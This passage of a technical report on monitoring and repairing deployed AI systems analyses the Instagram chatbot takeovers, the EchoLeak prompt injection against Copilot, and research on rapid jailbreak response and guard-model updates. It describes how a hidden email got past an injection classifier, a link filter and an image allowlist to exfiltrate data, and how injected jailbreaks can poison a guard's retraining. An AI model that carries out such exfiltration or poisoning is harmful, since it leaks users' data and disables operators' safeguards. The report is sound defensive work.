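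Whether the rule works depends on what the monitor accepts as verification. In the hackers' video, the assistant sends a code to the new address and the attacker types it back. This proves only that the person in the chat can read mail at that address, not that the address belongs to the account's owner. If the monitor had recorded a correct code as a verify event, every takeover would have satisfied the rule. To be useful, the monitor would have had to rely on the addresses that were on the account before the conversation, or accept a new address only after the owner had confirmed it through an old one.

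It would also have stopped some honest people. Meta admitted that real owners may be among the 20,225, which suggests that the faulty path also helped a few people who had lost their old addresses. Under Meta's rules the system should have rejected them too, so stopping them would not count as a false alarm, but an operator would still need another way to help such customers.

The same check in the code would have prevented the takeovers without any monitor. Meta has promised to add this check before it relaunches the tool. The system will then compare the requested address with the account's existing information before starting a reset.

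But Meta meant to have this check and got it wrong, and an independent monitor might not have made the same mistake. The closest thing to such a monitor in the public record is a proposal by the forum user parable to search Meta's records for accounts that the AI assistant had "recovered" and whose usernames had changed soon afterwards. That search would miss a thief who read someone's messages without changing the username, but it needs only two events that Meta presumably logs.

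### EchoLeak, where a monitor was running

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the flaw from public documents. They did not reproduce the attack, and Microsoft does not publish how its filters work, so their explanation of each failure is partly inference.

The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot searches the employee's mail and files and finds the email. The instructions tell Copilot to copy the most sensitive details it has found into a web address and to include that address in its answer as the location of an image. The program that displays the answer tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker. The employee does not have to click on anything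 or even open the email.

Three protections should have prevented this, and the attack got round them in turn:

1. A classifier, which served as an inline monitor, checked incoming content for prompt injections. The email was worded as an ordinary business request to the employee, and the classifier let it through.
2. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It did not recognise one of the ways of writing a link.
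3. A browser restriction allowed images only from approved sites. One of the approved sites was a Microsoft service that could fetch other addresses on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own system.

Permission checks could not help, because Copilot is supposed to read whatever the employee may read.

Aim Labs could study one layer of defence at a time and keep each solution while working on the next, so it needed to find only one gap in each. Three layers that each independently missed 10% of attacks would let through only one in 1,000, but that calculation assumes an attacker who sends the same message whatever happens.

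Microsoft began repairs in April, completed them on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips links and images of the relevant kind from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Victims would have been unlikely to notice an attack, because the email also told Copilot not to mention the message, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft's statement therefore depends on its own records. These may have been quite good, since the stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service, but the public accounts do not describe a search of the logs.

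### Whether a trace rule would have stopped EchoLeak

A rule for EchoLeak is harder to write than one for reset links. An operator wants to forbid web requests that carry confidential data, but a monitor cannot easily recognise such data when it is encoded in a web address. A stricter rule is easier to check: after Copilot has read an outsider's email, its answer may not cause any request to an outside site. This rule is a two-state machine, like Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file.

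Even this rule might have failed, because the request went to an approved Microsoft service. A monitor that compared site names with a list would have allowed it, as the browser did. To block the request, the monitor would have had to treat any service that fetches other addresses as an outside site. The rule would also remove images and previews from many harmless answers, because most employees receive mail from outsiders every day.

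Reddy and Gujral prefer to change what Copilot reads. If it had answered questions about internal projects only from internal sources, and used outside email only when the employee asked for it, the model would never have received the attacker's email alongside the confidential files. Copilot would then sometimes miss a relevant message from a customer. More thorough redesigns, such as CaMeL, prevent outside text from determining which actions the assistant takes.

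The two researchers also assess eight remedies against each step of the attack. They expect strict limits on outgoing requests to stop the leak, but they expect detectors that scan outgoing traffic for personal data and web addresses to miss it. One sentence in the paper attributes these assessments to tests. Elsewhere, the researchers call them theoretical and say they ran no experiments, so the assessments are only predictions, though reasonable ones.

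### The two cases compared

| | Instagram takeovers | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in defence that failed | Check that the email address belonged to the account | Link filter and browser restriction |
| Monitoring | Reported use of location as a signal, which a VPN defeated | Injection classifier, which missed the email |
| Who noticed | Outsiders, and then Meta | Aim Labs |
| Time until discovery | 44 days after the first takeover in Meta's filing | Unknown, with no known attack before it |
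| Time from discovery to repair | Tool disabled the same day | About four months |
| What the company did | Shut down the tool, cancelled links and secured accounts | Changed Copilot on its own servers |
| Known harm | Up to 20,225 accounts | None |

Microsoft took far longer than Meta to fix its flaw after learning of it, but the known harm was far smaller. The main reason is probably who found each flaw, for which neither company deserves much credit. Aim Labs kept Microsoft's flaw private until Microsoft had fixed it, while the people who found Instagram's exploited it and then taught others to do the same.

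The cases also call for different monitors. On Instagram, a text classifier would have been nearly useless, but a simple rule about events could have stopped the whole incident. With Copilot, a rule about events could have helped only if its author had thought of the one approved service that forwarded requests.

### Which incidents become public

If a monitor had blocked the first reset link on 17 April and someone at Meta had fixed the bug that afternoon, there would have been no victims, no letters to attorneys general and probably no news coverage. Incident reports therefore mostly cover cases in which monitors were absent or failed. Developers' misuse reports have the opposite bias, because they list what the company caught and leave out what it missed.

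The effect can make a good monitor look worthless. Suppose one company has no monitor, and 20 attacks get past its built-in defences in a year. Another company is a bigger target, and 1,000 attacks get past its built-in defences, but its monitor stops 980 of them. Each company has 20 incidents. Readers of the incident reports will learn that the second company's monitor failed 20 times, but can't tell that it stopped 98% of the attacks that got past the built-in defences.

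Conspicuous attacks are also more likely to become public than quiet ones. The Instagram thieves defaced famous accounts, sold names and posted videos. Someone who used the same flaw only to read a former partner's messages would have attracted much less attention, and might have continued undetected if the thieves had been discreet too. EchoLeak is public because a security company had a professional interest in publishing it.

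The judgements about what would have helped are inferences as well. Nobody has rerun the takeovers with the reset rule in place, and Meta has not published which events its systems recorded. The attackers would also have reacted. In the Hacker News thread, another user describes being notified by email on 31 May that an unfamiliar phone number had been added to their account. That may have been an unrelated attack, but it suggests that thieves might have switched to adding phone numbers if a rule had covered only email addresses. The claim that a working address check would have stopped the known method is much better supported, because Meta wrote in its letter that this check failed.

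Incident databases cannot fix these gaps, and they can add errors of their own. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* describes a flaw that the security company Radware found and that OpenAI repaired in December 2025. An attacker could reportedly use ChatGPT's memory and its connections to other services to steal a user's data without any action by the user, and to keep access afterwards. The entry classes this as an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that thefts had already occurred. But it identifies no victims and gives no number or date for the thefts, and its summary is labelled "AI generated". Researchers often demonstrate a flaw by stealing data from their own test accounts, and a summary could easily misreport such a demonstration as a crime. Until a first-hand account establishes whether real users' data was stolen, ZombieAgent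 is better evidence of a serious flaw in ChatGPT than of harm to users.

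## Repairing a failure after it has been detected

After an alarm, an operator has to stop the ongoing harm and also remove its cause, which the fastest measures usually leave in place. Meta disabled its account-recovery tool on the day it discovered the Instagram takeovers. That contained the damage, but the address check was still broken, and switching the tool back on would have let the thieves take over accounts again.

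### From one detail to the whole model

The table lists the main interventions, starting with those that affect the least. The times are rough and depend on how well the operator has prepared.

| Intervention | How fast it acts | Cost to harmless users | Does the weakness remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact a detail | Within the reply or tool call | A missing detail | Yes |
| Block or rewrite a reply or action | Before it takes effect | A refusal or a vaguer answer | Yes |
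| Stop a reply midway | Within a few words of the alarm | Half an answer | Yes |
| End the session | Seconds | Starting again | Yes |
| Suspend the account | Seconds, or days with human review | No service until an appeal succeeds | Yes, for every other account |
| Disable a tool | Minutes | Everyone loses the function | Yes, but nobody can reach it through that tool |
| Update the detector | About one to ten days | Possible new false alarms | Yes, though similar attacks are harder |
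| Change the code | Hours to months | Little, if the change is right | No, if it covers every route |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Different answers for everyone | Probably, in a weaker form |

An inline monitor performs the actions in the first three rows, and none of them prevents a second attempt. Stopping a reply midway also leaves the user with any text already shown, so it is a poor choice when the first line could contain somebody's address.

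Suspension works best when new accounts are hard to get. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks customers' identities. After repeated suspicious requests, it temporarily suspends the account, then warns the user, and bans the account if the requests continue. These measures would have done little against the Instagram thieves, who posed as the locked-out owners of other people's accounts.

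Disabling a tool is the strongest quick measure, but also the least selective. When Meta did it, owners who really were locked out of their accounts also lost the assistant's help. But it gives engineers time to repair the code without new victims in the meantime, if the operator can switch off one tool without taking down the whole chatbot.

Jailbreaks often involve no tool that could be disabled. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), classifiers can often be adjusted in 1–10 days, while new defence techniques or changes to the system's design take weeks to months. The choice of repair depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what the repair requires and how the repair would affect legitimate users.

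### What each day of delay costs

The number of successful attacks is roughly

rate of successful attacks × (time to detect + time to fix)

A monitor can reduce the rate of successful attacks by blocking some of them, and can shorten the time to detect. A "fix" here is anything that stops the attacks, so disabling a tool counts even if the code is still faulty.

The 20,225 Instagram accounts average at most about 450 a day over the 45 days in Meta's filing, as reported by Gizmodo. Because the shutdown was immediate, nearly all of the exposure came from slow detection. If the rate was constant and Meta had detected and stopped the attacks by the end of the second day, the thieves would have taken about 900 accounts, sparing around 19,300 owners.

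Early detection would have helped much less without the quick shutdown. If Meta had found the flaw on day two but left the tool running for another ten days while engineers wrote a patch, the total would have been about 5,400 (450 × 12).

The takeover rate was probably not constant, because instructions spread on Telegram on the last two days. If half of the takeovers happened then, the earlier rate would have been about 235 a day, and detection on day two would have limited the total to about 470. Even detection on 29 May would have prevented about 10,000 takeovers, compared with 900 under a constant rate. An operator who learns of a flaw before the public does should therefore expect the rate to rise suddenly.

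For EchoLeak the product was zero despite the slow repair, because there were no known attacks, but Microsoft could not have counted on that.

The formula works for harms that add up one account at a time. It fits weapons misuse badly, because one success may do all the harm, but someone may need the chatbot's help for months to get there. If a new attempt starts every 1/s days and each needs L days of access to a jailbroken model, the number that finish before the repair is roughly

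s × (time to detect + time to fix − L)

or zero if the bracket is negative. With L at 60 days, a response within 30 days stops everyone who started after the jailbreak appeared. The exceptions are people who had already made progress by other means.

Clymer and colleagues include such people in a simulation. In their example, risk crossed the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. They chose the inputs for illustration and say the argument fails for harms that take only a few days or a few requests. Anthropic similarly relies on the assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but admits that someone might get a plan quickly and carry it out without the model. If that is realistic, a ten-day repair comes too late, and only blocking the first attempt helps.

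### One observed attack, a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rapid Response* that people had broken even strong defences within hours of release. So they tried to learn as much as possible from the first few successful attacks, rather than build a detector that resists every attack.

Their method has four steps:

1. The operator discovers a successful jailbreak after the fact.
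2. A language model summarises how it works and writes similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The operator retrains a guard model on these variants, together with harmless messages.
4. The operator resets the threshold so that the system refuses about as often as before.

They tested this on six families of jailbreak, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 screening the input to three chatbots. For each family, they tried up to 1,000 times to generate variants. They then measured how often two kinds of new attack succeeded. One kind used the same technique on different requests, and the other used an altered version of the technique that the guard had not trained on.

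Peng and colleagues found that retraining on one observed example per attack family cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered ones. They also had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks. With one example, these patterns cut the success rate of the same kind of attack more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than retraining did. A pattern can closely fit the wording of known attacks without capturing what they have in common.

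Most of the benefit of retraining came from the variants. Averaged over both kinds of attack, about 12% of attacks still succeeded when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed attack, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full number of variants. The success rate was about 40% lower when the most capable model wrote the variants than when the least capable one did, though it did not fall steadily as model capability increased.

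Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly an artefact, because the harmless training and test messages came from the same collection, which the original guard had probably never trained on. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker might exploit the updating process.

### Recognising that an attack is new

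Rapid Response assumes that somebody notices the first attack. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this detection in *AdaptiveGuard*. Some of them work at Transurban, a toll-road company that has built a support chatbot for drivers.

The researchers first tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests in plain English, and it blocked 72%. When they disguised the same requests in three ways, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. Many disguises make a prompt look unlike ordinary English, so they built a small guard that checks for unfamiliar inputs as well as harmful ones.

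The guard turns each prompt into a list of numbers and measures how far it lies from typical safe and unsafe prompts. With only one number per prompt, the measure would be

distance = |value − average| / standard deviation

If ordinary prompts average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a prompt with a value of 16 has a distance of 3. The Mahalanobis distance extends this calculation to the whole list of numbers and accounts for those that tend to rise and fall together. In the best setting, the guard marks a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearer group exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts.

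This detector identified 95.5% of 1,050 disguised attacks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. That works out to about 33 false flags among the test's 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a million ordinary messages would produce about 35,000 false flags.

Yang and colleagues then updated the guard one attack at a time. It reached its best detection rate for a new family after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. The slowest family took 38 updates. On the 954 ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, the guard's F1 score stayed at about 85%, while the larger Llama Guard ended at 80%.

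Of the 954 prompts, 640 were unsafe, so if F1 measures success at finding unsafe prompts, a guard that flagged every prompt would also score 80%. Every update trains the guard to flag something, so a separate false positive rate would have shown whether it was starting to flag too many safe prompts. The updates also used only attacks that the guard had correctly marked as unfamiliar, so the test doesn't show what happens when the guard is updated on an honest customer's unusual message.

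### Sangfor's one-day updates

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Sangfor Technologies, a company based in Shenzhen, has used since April to automatically update the guard model in a live product. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training messages, half of them harmless, and check the labels. The system selects the messages that the current guard classifies wrongly or with low confidence, adds some easier ones, and retrains the guard on them.

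An update takes 16–24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas Sangfor's manual process took 40–90 hours. In two months the system resolved 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. Before release, the new guard normally has to score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one.

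The harmless half of the training data turned out to be essential, because the old guard did not always fail by missing attacks:

| Threat | Caught before | False positives before | Caught after | False positives after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 17.8% | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 66.9% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

In the second row, the old guard already caught nearly every attack, but only because it flagged most role-play. The repair was almost entirely a matter of training it not to flag harmless users. When Ming and colleagues trained only on the difficult messages, the false positive rate in the gambling test was 8.8% instead of 1.5%. Updates can also raise false positives in leading products, as happened in routine coding when Anthropic added a classifier for Claude Fable 5.

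Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on their threats. Its novelty detector never flagged two kinds of misinformation, because the messages looked like ordinary text, so the guard learned nothing from them. It flagged 20–60% of the messages for the other four threats as unfamiliar. The researchers have an interest in showing a rival system's weaknesses, but this weakness follows from the design, because unusual form can help reveal a disguised attack but not a plainly worded one.

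Their own system still depends on people to notice most threats. It searches live traffic for groups of messages whose meaning is far from the training data, but it alerts staff only when a group contains at least 30 messages. If five such messages arrive each day, the alert takes six days. The system would then need less than a day to repair the guard, so speeding up the retraining further would achieve little.

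*GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak collections and research papers on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to its reference material without human involvement. Weekly searches add an average delay of three and a half days, and they cannot find unpublished attacks. *DARWIN* (2026) trains its guard against an automated attacker that keeps changing its methods, which could expose a weakness before anyone exploits it. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine test collections. That figure does not include false alarms, and the collections cannot show whether the automated attacker produces the same attacks as human attackers.

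### Attackers who write the training data

A detector that learns from attacks gives attackers some influence over what it learns. Huang, Chang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Rapid Poison* (2026) on a copy of the Rapid Response process, with Llama Guard 4 as the guard. They used prompt injection, hiding instructions in jailbreaks that the operator would collect. The language model that wrote variants of these jailbreaks followed the instructions and produced the training examples the attacker wanted.

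About 18 altered jailbreaks were enough to corrupt 1% of the 6,000 training examples. In one test the updated guard flagged every harmless question in a particular text format, but fewer than 0.3% of the same questions in other formats. If one message in 1,000 uses that format, the overall false positive rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which an operator could easily overlook. A second version of the attack made the guard miss up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a theme the attacker had chosen.

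Two countermeasures helped. A language model that screened incoming prompts for jailbreaks missed 10.3% of the altered jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of other prompts. Using Meta SecAlign, a model that resists prompt injection, to write the variants reduced false positives on legal questions from 98% to zero. But Huang and colleagues used fixed attacks, and they expect attacks adapted to the defence to succeed more often.

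Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly to make poisoning harder. But the reviewer has to read the text as well as check that the jailbreak works, because the altered jailbreaks were designed to pass that check. It would also make sense to measure false positives separately by subject and format before each release. These checks delay the fix, which is another reason to contain an attack first. If the affected tool is disabled, no more accounts are lost during a two-day review.

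### A better detector in front of a missing check

For many jailbreaks, updating the detector is the best repair available because no faulty line of code caused them. The Instagram failure did involve faulty code, in the address check. If Meta had left that check as it was and trained a guard model on the thieves' messages, the guard would have scored very well on the known attacks. But it would also have blocked owners who made the same request honestly, and a thief who found a new wording would still have received the reset link.

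Repairing the code takes more than correcting one comparison, because attackers may be able to reach the same flaw by another route. Whittaker reports that Meta removed the code path that let the chatbot reset accounts and began checking its other chatbots. The operator also has to undo what the attackers have done. Meta, for example, made affected users reset their passwords, according to The Decoder.

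Engineers should then replay the original attack against the repaired system and keep monitoring for violations of the rule the attack broke. A log of each reset link, the address it went to and the addresses already on the account would have let Meta determine within a day whether the losses users reported on 2 June came from the old flaw.
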